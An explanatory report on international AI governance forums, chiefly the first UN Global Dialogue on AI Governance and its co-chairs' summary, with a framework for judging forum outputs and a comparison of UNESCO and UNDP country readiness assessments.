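# What international AI governance dialogues produce: gap assessments, guidance for institutions and roadmaps between regions

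## What international AI dialogues are and what they can produce

International AI dialogues are recurring meetings at which governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence, usually with companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part. They range from a United Nations forum open to every country to a process belonging to the seven governments of the G7. These dialogues, or forums, cannot bind those who attend, so a government can take part and change nothing without breaking any rule.

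International AI dialogues are hard to judge because nearly all of them end with some document. The document may be little more than a record of who spoke, or it may be something a regulator or a company can use. An output is anything a forum produces that others can use: a document, a tool, a pledge, or a working arrangement such as a network of agencies.

### The main forums

The forum with the widest membership is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, created the Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Governments and other participants meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. They first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meet again in New York in May 2027. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three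 legal scholars call the Dialogue the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it harder for participants to agree on anything of substance.

The AI summits are more loosely organised, with each host setting its own agenda. The first, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the US and China, adopted a non-binding declaration (Fortune, 2026). The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027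 AI Summit* (2026).

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the framework that companies use to report how they follow the code. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that officials updated this framework in May 2026, but G7 leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their summit texts a month later.

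Two older organisations have also produced international texts on AI. In 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, went further and drew up a treaty on AI, which it opened for signature in 2024.

Government institutes that test AI models also have their own network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the UK the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts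 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are technical bodies, so their meetings are more like engineering conferences than diplomatic sessions.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is planned to be based in Shanghai. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of AI governance initiatives of all kinds at 2,220 by November 2025.

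### Binding texts, negotiated texts and chairs' summaries

Whether a text binds anyone and whether governments agreed its wording are separate matters, and people often run them together.

A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention, is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. Declarations, codes of conduct and recommendations are not binding, even when formally signed. A UN General Assembly resolution cannot order governments to regulate AI, but it can decide the UN's internal matters, which is how the Assembly created a panel and a Dialogue.

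A negotiated text is one whose wording governments have agreed, whether or not it binds them. Governments take small differences in wording seriously because they can change what a text covers, as the drafts of that same resolution show. In the third revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the resolution "focuses on" AI outside the military. The fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, replaces "focuses on" with "limited to" and extends the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The Assembly adopted the stricter version. This change to the preamble took military AI off the agenda of every later meeting, although Secretary-General António Guterres still called for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening in Geneva.

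The chairs write a co-chairs' summary on their own responsibility, and the participants neither negotiate nor adopt it. For each UN Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who pick the main topics and draft the summary. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest by the UN's office for digital technologies, the co-chairs of the first Dialogue "observed four areas of emerging convergence". Because this is the co-chairs' observation, it can't be cited as something a government agreed to. The same is true of the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, which came from a separate meeting that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, held in Geneva a year earlier. In its first line, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) present it as a summary "by the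 co-chairs" that draws on the discussions.

*UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society groups, sorts digital policy processes into three classes: those with legally binding outcomes, those that set norms, and those that only discuss. The UN Dialogue is in the last class, and the guide says of its summary that the lack of negotiation "reduces its political weight". That seems right, but the lack of negotiation also lets the chairs finish a summary without every government's approval and record disagreements that the parties might have preferred to blur. The first two co-chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, a statement that any delegation could have fought in a negotiated text.

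The Dialogue will soon have to attempt both forms. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second session must hold consultations for governments to agree on "common understandings" in priority areas. Getting governments to agree is much harder than having two ambassadors make an observation, though the agreement still won't be law.

### Why a forum without legal power may matter

UN officials have described modest aims for the Dialogue. In a draft note on its themes, the United Nations proposed that it could connect existing efforts elsewhere and promote coherence among them, "where feasible". This work might change what governments do in several ways, for which the evidence is uneven.

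Shared information is the easiest result of these dialogues to see. The UN's scientific panel must present its report at every Dialogue, so a delegation from a country with no AI research institute hears the same evidence as everyone else. The first report included an estimate that the US holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

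International dialogues can produce common terms that are later used elsewhere, including in law. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists, some of whom said that Chinese AI law uses the risk categories of the international AI safety reports, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Those categories are misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. If the specialists are right, a non-binding process has shaped binding rules in a country that many people assume ignores such processes. However, their remarks are anonymous, and no particular law is named. Regulators who define an "AI incident" in the same way can also compare their figures, which is a first step towards interoperability, the ability of different governance systems to recognise or work with each other's rules, tests and documents.

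A declaration can put reputational pressure on governments if it names the countries that endorse it. The Council of the EU has published a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration that still has the placeholders A, B and C in its list of endorsing countries. Once the countries are named, a journalist or an opposition party can ask a particular government what it has done, but this only creates pressure if someone does ask and the government cares about its reputation.

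Non-binding declarations sometimes lead to funding. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. By July 2026 the US State Department was inviting applications for three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The UN Dialogue has no comparable funding. The General Assembly asked for it to run "within existing resources" and left donors to pay the travel costs of participants from developing countries.

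The last route is the deadline. The common understandings are meant to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. That review is due in September 2027, according to de Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Assembly may also decide then whether the Dialogue continues, since its present mandate covers only one more session. With a fixed deadline and their forum's future at stake, diplomats have a reason to stop restating positions, but also a reason to settle for something bland. It isn't obvious which reason will prove stronger.

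### Four kinds of output

A **gap assessment** compares what a country or the international system has in place with a stated standard, and shows what is missing. Camelli and de Mooij give a short one when they report that 118 countries have no part in the existing international initiatives on AI governance. Their standard is that every country should take part. An assessment is only as persuasive as its standard, and someone who thinks that only the countries building advanced AI need to take part could accept the figure and see no gap.

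**Institutional guidance** tells a ministry, regulator, agency or company how to carry out an agreed principle. The testing institutes' network completed its first such document in July 2026, for outside evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI models they did not build. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, lists the document's contents, which include how to choose a benchmark that fits the question, how to keep settings and scoring consistent so that evaluations are comparable, and how to draw out a model's full ability instead of recording its first weak attempt. Evaluators could use this guidance immediately. It can be traced to the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments issued a statement of intent on AI safety science. The institutes built their network on that statement in November 2024 and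 completed the guidance 20 months later.

A **pledge** is a public promise by a named government or company to do something. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, the G7 leaders committed to AI systems that suit the user's age, such as chatbots that adapt their language for children. Three weeks later, in Geneva, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, which remains a proposal until somebody signs it.

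A **roadmap** lists actions in order and, when complete, gives each one an owner, a date, resources and a review. Camelli and de Mooij drafted the outline of one for the UN Dialogue, to be worked out over its first two sessions. Its six annexes include a common framework for testing the most advanced models, guidelines for governments' own use of AI, and a mechanism to help national rules fit together. Governments have not adopted it. An older UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society, offers an example of the review part. Its 2026 forum worked on roadmaps alongside revised indicators and a report every two years.

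### Four questions to ask of any output

It is easy to say that a forum "worked" and mean four quite different things by it. The questions to separate are these:

1. Did the forum deliver the output?
2. Did the intended users take it up, for example in a law, a budget or a procedure?
3. Did they implement it, that is, do what it called for?
4. Did it have an effect, meaning a change in the world that would not have happened without it?

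In a hypothetical pledge, 20 governments at a summit promise that within two years each will open a public register of the AI systems its agencies use to decide welfare claims, so that people can find out whether AI was used in refusing their claims.

The host publishes the text with 20 names under it. The forum has delivered, and anyone can check this on the day.

Over the next year, 14 of the 20 write the register into a law, a budget or a ministry's procedures, which counts as uptake. The other six issue a press release and do nothing further.

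At the end of the two years, eight governments have a working register. Among the other six of the 14, some passed a decree but never hired anyone to carry it out, and others are still arguing about which systems count. A compliance score, which measures how far governments did what they pledged, would be 40%, because eight of 20 have implemented the pledge.

Five of the eight countries that opened registers had already passed the necessary law before the summit, and they signed the pledge because it required nothing new of them. The pledge can therefore have led to three registers at most. If 20 similar countries did not sign, and six of them opened registers in the same two years, the difference would suggest that the pledge produced about two registers. Even that may be too high, because governments that sign such pledges are probably keener on registers to begin with. Opening a register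 is also not the final aim. If no claimant ever looks at it, and the agencies go on refusing the same people for the same reasons, the pledge has not changed the outcome of anyone's welfare claim.

Answering yes to one question therefore leaves the next one open, and even a no doesn't settle all the later ones. For example, if two of the six countries that never signed the pledge took the idea from it, the compliance score leaves them out, and comparing the six with the signatories makes the pledge seem to have had less effect than it did.

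## How the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced its summary

The UN's Global Dialogue has completed one full cycle, from its mandate in August 2025 to the co-chairs' summary in September 2026. Governments wrote the mandate, and in doing so settled much of what the summary could be before the discussions in Geneva began.

### The mandate and its drafts

Governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) by consensus, as resolution 79/325. The resolution limits the Dialogue to civilian AI and two days a year, and calls for only one document from each meeting, a co-chairs' summary. It provided no new money, so four UN bodies formed a joint secretariat alongside their other work. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), they were the Secretary-General's executive office, the office for digital technologies, UNESCO and the International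 Telecommunication Union (ITU).

Paragraph 8 of the resolution deals with what governments should eventually agree among themselves, and it changed with every draft. The second revised draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* proposed that governments write a "substantive chapter" on AI into the already planned review of the Global Digital Compact. The third draft went much further. Two diplomats would have led consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance, for governments to adopt before the review. The fourth draft replaced that resolution with a declaration, which governments would have written in "intergovernmental negotiations" and which companies and civil society groups could then have endorsed.

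The adopted text has neither a resolution nor a declaration, only the consultations on "common understandings", to which everyone else may contribute.

When governments dropped the declaration, they gave up a recognisable form but no legal force, since none of these versions would have bound anyone. A declaration has a title, wording that delegations have gone through line by line, and usually a list of those who endorse it. "Common understandings" could be a page of bullet points attached to a letter. Companies also escaped the reputational pressure that such a list would have put on them under the fourth draft. The drafts don't show who wanted the changes. The weaker wording may have been a reasonable concession for consensus, since a forum that the US or China had voted against would have been worth much less.

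The list of subjects for discussion grew during drafting. The second draft had six subjects, one of which was just "capacity gaps". From the third draft on, that item also covered developing countries' access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and a seventh item covered open-source software, open data and open models. Developing countries stood to gain most from these additions, and access to technology later became a main subject in Geneva.

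### Consultations and themes

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN. At a press briefing before the Geneva meeting, López said the process aimed for tangible outcomes, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports.

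Thematic, regional and online consultations began in January 2026. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the technology news site IT-Online. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant.

In the questionnaire, respondents could pick up to four priorities from the resolution's list of subjects and add proposals. In Derechos Digitales' *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked for a way to track financing and for a capacity-building plan that countries would carry out nationally.

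Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Anyone could write in, so the figures describe the people who cared enough to respond, not a representative sample of each group. Respondents had four choices and could pick both subjects, so a government that put capacity-building first may still care a good deal about safety.

The co-chairs then grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes. "Opportunities and implications" covered AI's social, economic and cultural effects, and "bridging AI divides" covered capacity gaps and open-source AI. A third theme combined safety with interoperability, and a fourth combined human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation writes that keeping all governments on board in the lead-up to Geneva took careful political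 deliberation, including over the design of these themes.

Safety was third on the co-chairs' list of themes, although it is the first subject in the resolution. Aneja and Gupta object to this order. They think it reflects an assumption that more access to AI is always good, which hides the question of who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. Their question is fair, but governments had just ranked capacity-building first, and the co-chairs answered to governments.

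### Two days in Geneva

The programme left little time for participants to reply to one another. According to the session list in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the opening ceremony on 6 July took over an hour, and the scientific panel had an hour to present its report. Governments then had two hours for statements, and a session with other participants took another hour. In the afternoon, the sessions on opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time.

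Governments still waiting to speak had another hour and a half on 7 July, before a closing exchange called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". This brought the total time for government statements to three and a half hours, which would have given each delegation 77 seconds if all 163 had spoken. Group statements, such as those of the European Union and of the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries at the UN, eased the time pressure a little.

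According to IISD, a sustainable development research institute, Secretary-General António Guterres gave four priorities: safety, red lines (uses of AI that nobody should permit), capacity and transparency.

The United States took part in the meeting, although Aneja and Gupta criticise its absence. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, spoke there about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. The United States has most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, but it sent an adviser to a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended.

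UN officials used the Geneva meeting to launch new pages of the UN AI Resource Hub, a website that lists what UN bodies do on AI. The pages show governments which training courses, fellowships and technical help they can get, and were the most usable thing to appear in Geneva. They came from a different UN process, the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, in which governments asked for a map of such offers and wanted the results reported to the Dialogue. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counts 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87 (about 14%) involve more than one body. A ministry can use the website now, and the Dialogue's main contribution was a date and an audience for the report.

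Accounts of the attendance differ. Tanner and colleagues write that the UN convened all 193 member states. The legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! count more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and people from more than 1,000 organisations.

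These numbers probably count different things. All 193 UN member states could attend. The scholars took their figures from the UN's FAQ page, which was online before the meeting, so those figures may count people who registered rather than people who came. After the meeting, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also gave 163 delegations, which is the more reliable figure. About 30 member states therefore sent no delegation to the first universal forum on AI governance.

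### What the co-chairs wrote

López and Tammsaar released their summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the meeting. Its 18 pages cover how the process unfolded and where it should go next, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The part that people will cite is the four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET sets out. In short:

1. AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity, not access alone.
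2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Those who build and use AI must consider human rights throughout its life cycle, and in particular must protect children.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

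Governments seem unlikely to object to any of the four areas, because none includes a date, a sum of money or a named body that must act.

None of the areas of convergence is about safety, although most groups outside government had ranked it first, Guterres had put it first among his priorities, and it was one of the four themes. The areas mention risk only as a condition attached to AI's promise, and they include interoperability in the point about cooperation. Capacity, which governments ranked first, takes up one entire area and part of another.

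One explanation is that the co-chairs listened mainly to governments. Another is that an issue can matter to delegations without producing agreement. They may all worry about dangerous AI but disagree about what to do, which leaves a co-chair looking for agreement with nothing to record. The second explanation fits the co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the scope and priorities of AI governance. Either way, the four areas do not show what mattered most to participants.

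The convergence on human rights is weaker than the other three. The scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by Japan, Türkiye, a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building, or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, spoke explicitly of grounding AI in international human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments have no shared starting point on human rights.

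They may be reading too much into silence. A speaker with very little time leaves most things out, and Japan does not oppose human rights. All of these governments had also accepted a resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects. But the co-chairs' wording is loose enough to cover the disagreement, because a government can agree to consider human rights without accepting that any particular treaty limits what it does with AI.

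### The "Ten Pillars" of 2025

The co-chairs had the "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" to draw on, a statement from ITU's own dialogue in July 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) suggested that it could be a useful input to the UN Dialogue.

Both texts state that access to AI is not enough, that poorer countries need skills and institutions, that every kind of organisation should take part, and that national rules should be compatible.

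Al Mesmar and Bouverot went further on how to govern AI than the 2026 areas of convergence. Their ten pillars include transparency in how people build and test AI systems, technical standards and audits, energy and water use, and the governance of computing power and large models. The areas of convergence contain none of these, but Al Mesmar and Bouverot never mention human rights or children in their pillars.

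The chairs' positions probably explain the difference, since neither text was negotiated. Al Mesmar heads the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates and Bouverot was France's special envoy for AI, and nobody had to build an agreement on what they wrote. López and Tammsaar are UN ambassadors, and their successors must seek agreement among governments partly on the basis of the summary. An ambassador who lists audits as an area of convergence can expect an objection from a delegation that doesn't want them.

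The 2026 co-chairs were also more careful than Al Mesmar and Bouverot about whom they spoke for. They wrote that they "observed" convergence. Al Mesmar and Bouverot wrote that their text reflected their own vision, but also that it represented "the commitment of diverse stakeholders", although they could not make commitments for thousands of other people. Their first pillar was that AI governance should move from declarations to practical implementation, which critics of the UN Dialogue also demanded a year later.

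### How observers judged it

The case for a UN forum was mainly about legitimacy. Before the meeting, the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* that many of the countries behind the Dialogue valued it because the UN is the only platform open to every country. The first session did fairly well on legitimacy. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists in which more than one participant called the session the first genuine opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Aneja and Gupta, who are otherwise critical, credit the co-chairs with asking participants what the Dialogue should add to existing initiatives instead of assuming its value.

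The most common complaint is that it is unclear how discussion will lead to action. Some of the specialists found the discussion abstract and the path forward unclear, partly because the UN is about to change its leadership. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and affected communities documented many of the harms discussed long ago, so another forum for describing them adds little. They want the UN to separate questions that still need debate from well-documented harms, and to set expectations for companies and governments on those harms, including mandatory disclosure.

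The Dialogue can't make disclosure mandatory, but it could act on another suggestion from Aneja and Gupta and equip regulators and civil society groups with practical tools, such as standards for government purchasing of AI. This guidance for institutions would need staff and money but no new legal authority. Aneja and Gupta also complain that the Dialogue largely left out AI in war and in domestic surveillance. Governments excluded AI in war when they wrote the mandate, but nothing in it excluded surveillance by civilian agencies.

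A year before the meeting, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) named three problems, all of which remain: lack of funding, rivalry between the US and China, and the absence of enforcement.

If governments commit to anything, the scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! expect it to concern access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions on that access. They note that this theme recurred throughout the statements and suits the UN's development work. It also matches the governments' own ranking.

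A commitment on access faces two difficulties. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and computing infrastructure remain concentrated in the US and China, so a commitment that neither country supports would promise resources its supporters largely don't control. Aneja and Gupta also object that access may not be good in itself. The co-chairs partly answered this objection by calling for capacity and "not access alone", since a country with capable regulators can refuse AI systems as well as buy them. Access still looks like the most likely basis for a commitment, but a useful one would need to name a supplier and a budget.

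### What civil society asked for

On 31 July, after the meeting but before the summary, five civil society coalitions published their requests in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They addressed many directly to the co-chairs, so readers can compare the requests with the areas of convergence.

| Request from the coalitions | Closest match in the four areas of convergence |
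|---|---|
| Make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and deploying AI | Weigh opportunities against risks |
| Acknowledge that international human rights law already applies to AI | Consider human rights throughout the life cycle of AI |
| Call for bans or moratoria on unacceptable uses, with examples | None |
| Call for cooperation on who is liable when AI causes harm | None |
| Treat environmental effects as a core governance issue | None |
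| Build technical and institutional capacity, including control over data | Build capacity, not access alone; close divides in data, skills and institutions |
| Pay particular attention to children | Protect children in particular |

The matches are closest where the coalitions asked for support or protection in general terms, and weak or missing where a request would restrict what a company or government may do. In the line on human rights law, the choice of verb affects what governments must do. If the law "already applies", a government that breaks it is in the wrong today, whereas a government that must "consider" human rights only has to show that it thought about them.

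A gap in the right-hand column means that the co-chairs did not count the subject as an area of convergence, though participants may have raised it in Geneva. The coalitions' examples of red lines include biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and AI systems that enable lethal force. The co-chairs could hardly have taken up lethal force, because the process excludes military AI. The coalitions had a better case for the other examples, because they could cite a 2024 General Assembly resolution that, they say, already calls for such prohibitions, and Guterres had asked for red lines too. Presumably the co-chairs judged that governments would not agree on which red lines to include.

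Even where the summary matches the coalitions' proposals, it is hard to credit the coalitions. Guterres's proposed pledge and the G7 leaders' commitments gave the co-chairs other reasons to mention children. Participants at a side event in Geneva had already agreed that international AI forums have created places to exchange views but have not been open about how outside input shapes the results, according to the Global Network Initiative's event report. A short note with the summary, listing which proposals the co-chairs had used and which they had left out, would partly fix this.

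Some of the coalitions' requests were practical. They asked organisers to confirm speakers in advance, stop changing the panels in the last two weeks before the event, and help with visas, especially for people from the Global South. Chatham House had warned in 2025 that meeting only in Geneva and New York, the site of the next session, could create visa problems.

### The path to New York

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027 alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. This time the co-chairs need governments to reach an agreement. They have about six and a half months to prepare, roughly as long as the consultations before Geneva lasted. The scientific panel will have a new annual report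 by the time the session starts.

They are also the first people with a duty to use the summary, because paragraph 8 requires them to take it into account when they consult governments on common understandings. That makes uptake fairly easy to check in 2027. Anyone can compare the common understandings with the four areas to see what was kept, what became more specific and whether safety was restored.

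The specialists whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise did not expect substantive results from the General Assembly that began in September 2026 unless the US and China cooperated on particular problems, such as responding to incidents with AI models that anyone can download. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. A set of common understandings that assigned subjects to those institutions would help the UN do this, and governments might accept it more easily than new principles.

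The resolution places the review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which does not open until September 2027, so governments have about four months after the New York session to keep working on the common understandings. Tanner and colleagues write instead that the review coincides with the New York session.

The Dialogue's future depends on the same review. The second draft of the resolution provided that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed". Under the adopted text, their continuation "may be considered and decided upon", which leaves the Assembly free to do nothing. Governments set no end date for the Dialogue but have not arranged a session after New York.

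## Assessing gaps in AI governance, country by country and worldwide

Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva. Before a donor or ministry can act on that, someone has to find out which capacities a country lacks. UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) assess countries one at a time. A UN advisory body and the UN's scientific panel have looked for gaps worldwide.

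Behind every gap assessment is the same subtraction:

Gap = target level − assessed level

Calculating a gap is simple once someone has chosen a target and measured the current level. Most disputes about gap assessments concern the choice of target or the measurement.

### How UNESCO assesses a country

When UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, they also asked the agency for a way to assess how ready each interested country was to carry it out. UNESCO launched this method in Prague in December 2022. It consists of a long questionnaire and a procedure for answering it.

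According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), an assessment starts with either a government's request or a consultation among UNESCO's own offices. UNESCO then seeks high-level political support, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally, the team includes UNESCO staff, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and someone from the private sector. A local consultant or research organisation collects the answers and writes them up. A consulting firm did this in Ukraine, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. In India, the law firm Ikigai Law did it, and the process included consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

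The questions cover five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Some need a written answer. The legal part, for example, includes a request for the country's national AI strategy and ten follow-up questions, such as whether it has a detailed implementation plan, a budget, a body in charge and provisions for monitoring. Another question is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services.

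Other questions need a number, such as AI-related PhDs per capita or the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre. UNESCO can fill in many of these from international databases before the team starts. If a database doesn't include a country, the team may use local figures, even if they aren't fully comparable. UNESCO accepts that a team may not be able to answer every question, as long as it covers every category.

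Halfway through, the team can hold a workshop to deal with missing data, and may have to go back to the senior officials who backed the project to get it. The main check on the findings is a concluding workshop, where the team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment. This falls short of a peer review, in which experts from other countries assess the country against a common standard, because UNESCO brings in an independent international expert only "as needed".

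UNESCO publishes the final report online with a roadmap that recommends which institutions to build or strengthen. It does not rank countries. A government can ask for another assessment later to track its progress.

When UNESCO published Chile's report, it was working with more than fifty countries. That figure includes assessments at every stage, so fewer reports had been completed. Countries including India, El Salvador and Cambodia have since completed theirs.

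### What followed Chile's report

UNESCO spent a year on Chile's assessment with the Chilean government and the consultancy Foresight, in partnership with a private foundation. The report was meant to help Chile update its national AI policy and develop its governance frameworks and institutions.

In May 2024 Chile's government published an updated AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. In December 2024 Chile enacted a data protection law, which creates an agency to enforce it. These would appear on a list of results as a policy, a bill, a law and an institution, all within about a year of the report.

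UNESCO was not responsible for all of these changes. The data protection bill had been in Congress since 2017, four years before UNESCO's recommendation. The policy update was also planned before the report came out, since UNESCO wrote its advice for that update. Chile plausibly took up some of the advice, and the assessment may well have improved the policy's text. The case that UNESCO brought about the reforms is weaker, because Chile would probably have had a new policy and a data protection law anyway.

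A fair test of an assessment's effect would be to check, for each recommendation, whether work had begun before the assessment and whether a law, budget line or office followed. A repeat assessment would be a good time to do this, but it happens only if the government asks for one.

### How UNDP's assessment differs

UNDP's AI Landscape Assessment focuses more on what the government itself does. According to UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024), the assessment in Montenegro had three parts: the government as a user of AI, the government as an enabler of AI in the rest of the economy, and ethical AI. UNDP combines data analysis with consultations and, like UNESCO, often works with a local partner. In Viet Nam, the partner was a policy institute, according to UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025).

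The most visible difference is that UNDP gives scores. According to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund for development projects, Guatemala scored 2.0 out of 5 in the initial results, which put it in the second of five phases, called "opportunistic". People in Guatemala were already using AI, but in isolated projects without national coordination.

A score is easier for a minister to remember than a long report, but it leaves out more. A country with decent laws but no trained officials can get the same 2.0 as one with trained officials but weak laws.

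UNDP had completed 26 assessments by July 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), which draws lessons from the completed ones. UNDP worked in countries where the government wanted an assessment and where it suited UNDP's own priorities. The 26 are therefore not a representative sample of developing countries, and they probably over-represent governments that were already interested in AI.

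UNDP describes its assessment as a complement to UNESCO's, and in practice the two overlap. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) starts from UNESCO's recommendation. ITU has a third framework, which it builds from case studies of AI projects. ITU published the second edition in January 2026, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*. A small ministry could end up answering questions from three UN bodies about the same data and skills.

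### An example with three countries

Suppose a donor has money to help one of three countries and scores each from 0 to 5 on four capacities: AI law, trained staff at the regulator, the ability to test AI systems, and a complaints procedure for the public. The donor sets a target of 4 for each capacity. The numbers are invented, and the gaps are in brackets.

| Country | Law | Staff | Testing | Complaints | Average gap, equal weights | Average gap, law counted three times |
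|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (0) | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (2) | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| B | 1 (3) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1.75 | 1.50 |

With equal weights, Country A has the largest average gap and gets the money. If the donor counts law three times, Country B's average becomes (3×3 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 2.00, and B gets the money instead. The change in weights alone reverses the order of the three countries.

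Both sets of weights are defensible. People who think a regulator can do nothing without legal powers have reason to count law more heavily than people who have seen a good law go unused for lack of staff.

How the donor measures each gap can matter even more than the weights. Country A got full marks for having a law on paper, but its regulator has so few trained staff that it may never have opened a case. If the donor counts only enforced law, A's score for law might drop from 4 to 1. Its average gap would then rise to 2.75 with equal weights and 2.83 with law counted three times, so A would come first either way.

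The testing target is also debatable. A small country might reasonably rely on tests that other countries run, which would justify a target of 2 instead of 4. With equal weights, the original law scores and no credit for exceeding a target, the average gaps shrink to 1.50 for A and 1.25 for both B and C, so the donor would have little reason to prefer one country to another.

A donor can't avoid these choices, but can publish them, along with the rankings that a few other sets of weights produce. If one country comes first in every ranking, the donor can be fairly confident in that result. In this example the ranking depends too much on the weights for that, and the four separate gaps are more useful than the average.

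### Weak points of country assessments

The people with the best information about a government's use of AI usually work for that government. In UNESCO's procedure, the ministry in charge of AI sits on the team that assesses the country's AI governance. India's IT ministry and UNESCO jointly launched the country's report at an AI summit hosted by India. UNDP openly offers governments "political value" as well as technical insight, and a minister who wants political value will hope for a flattering report. None of this proves that anyone softened a finding, and India's report does name gaps.

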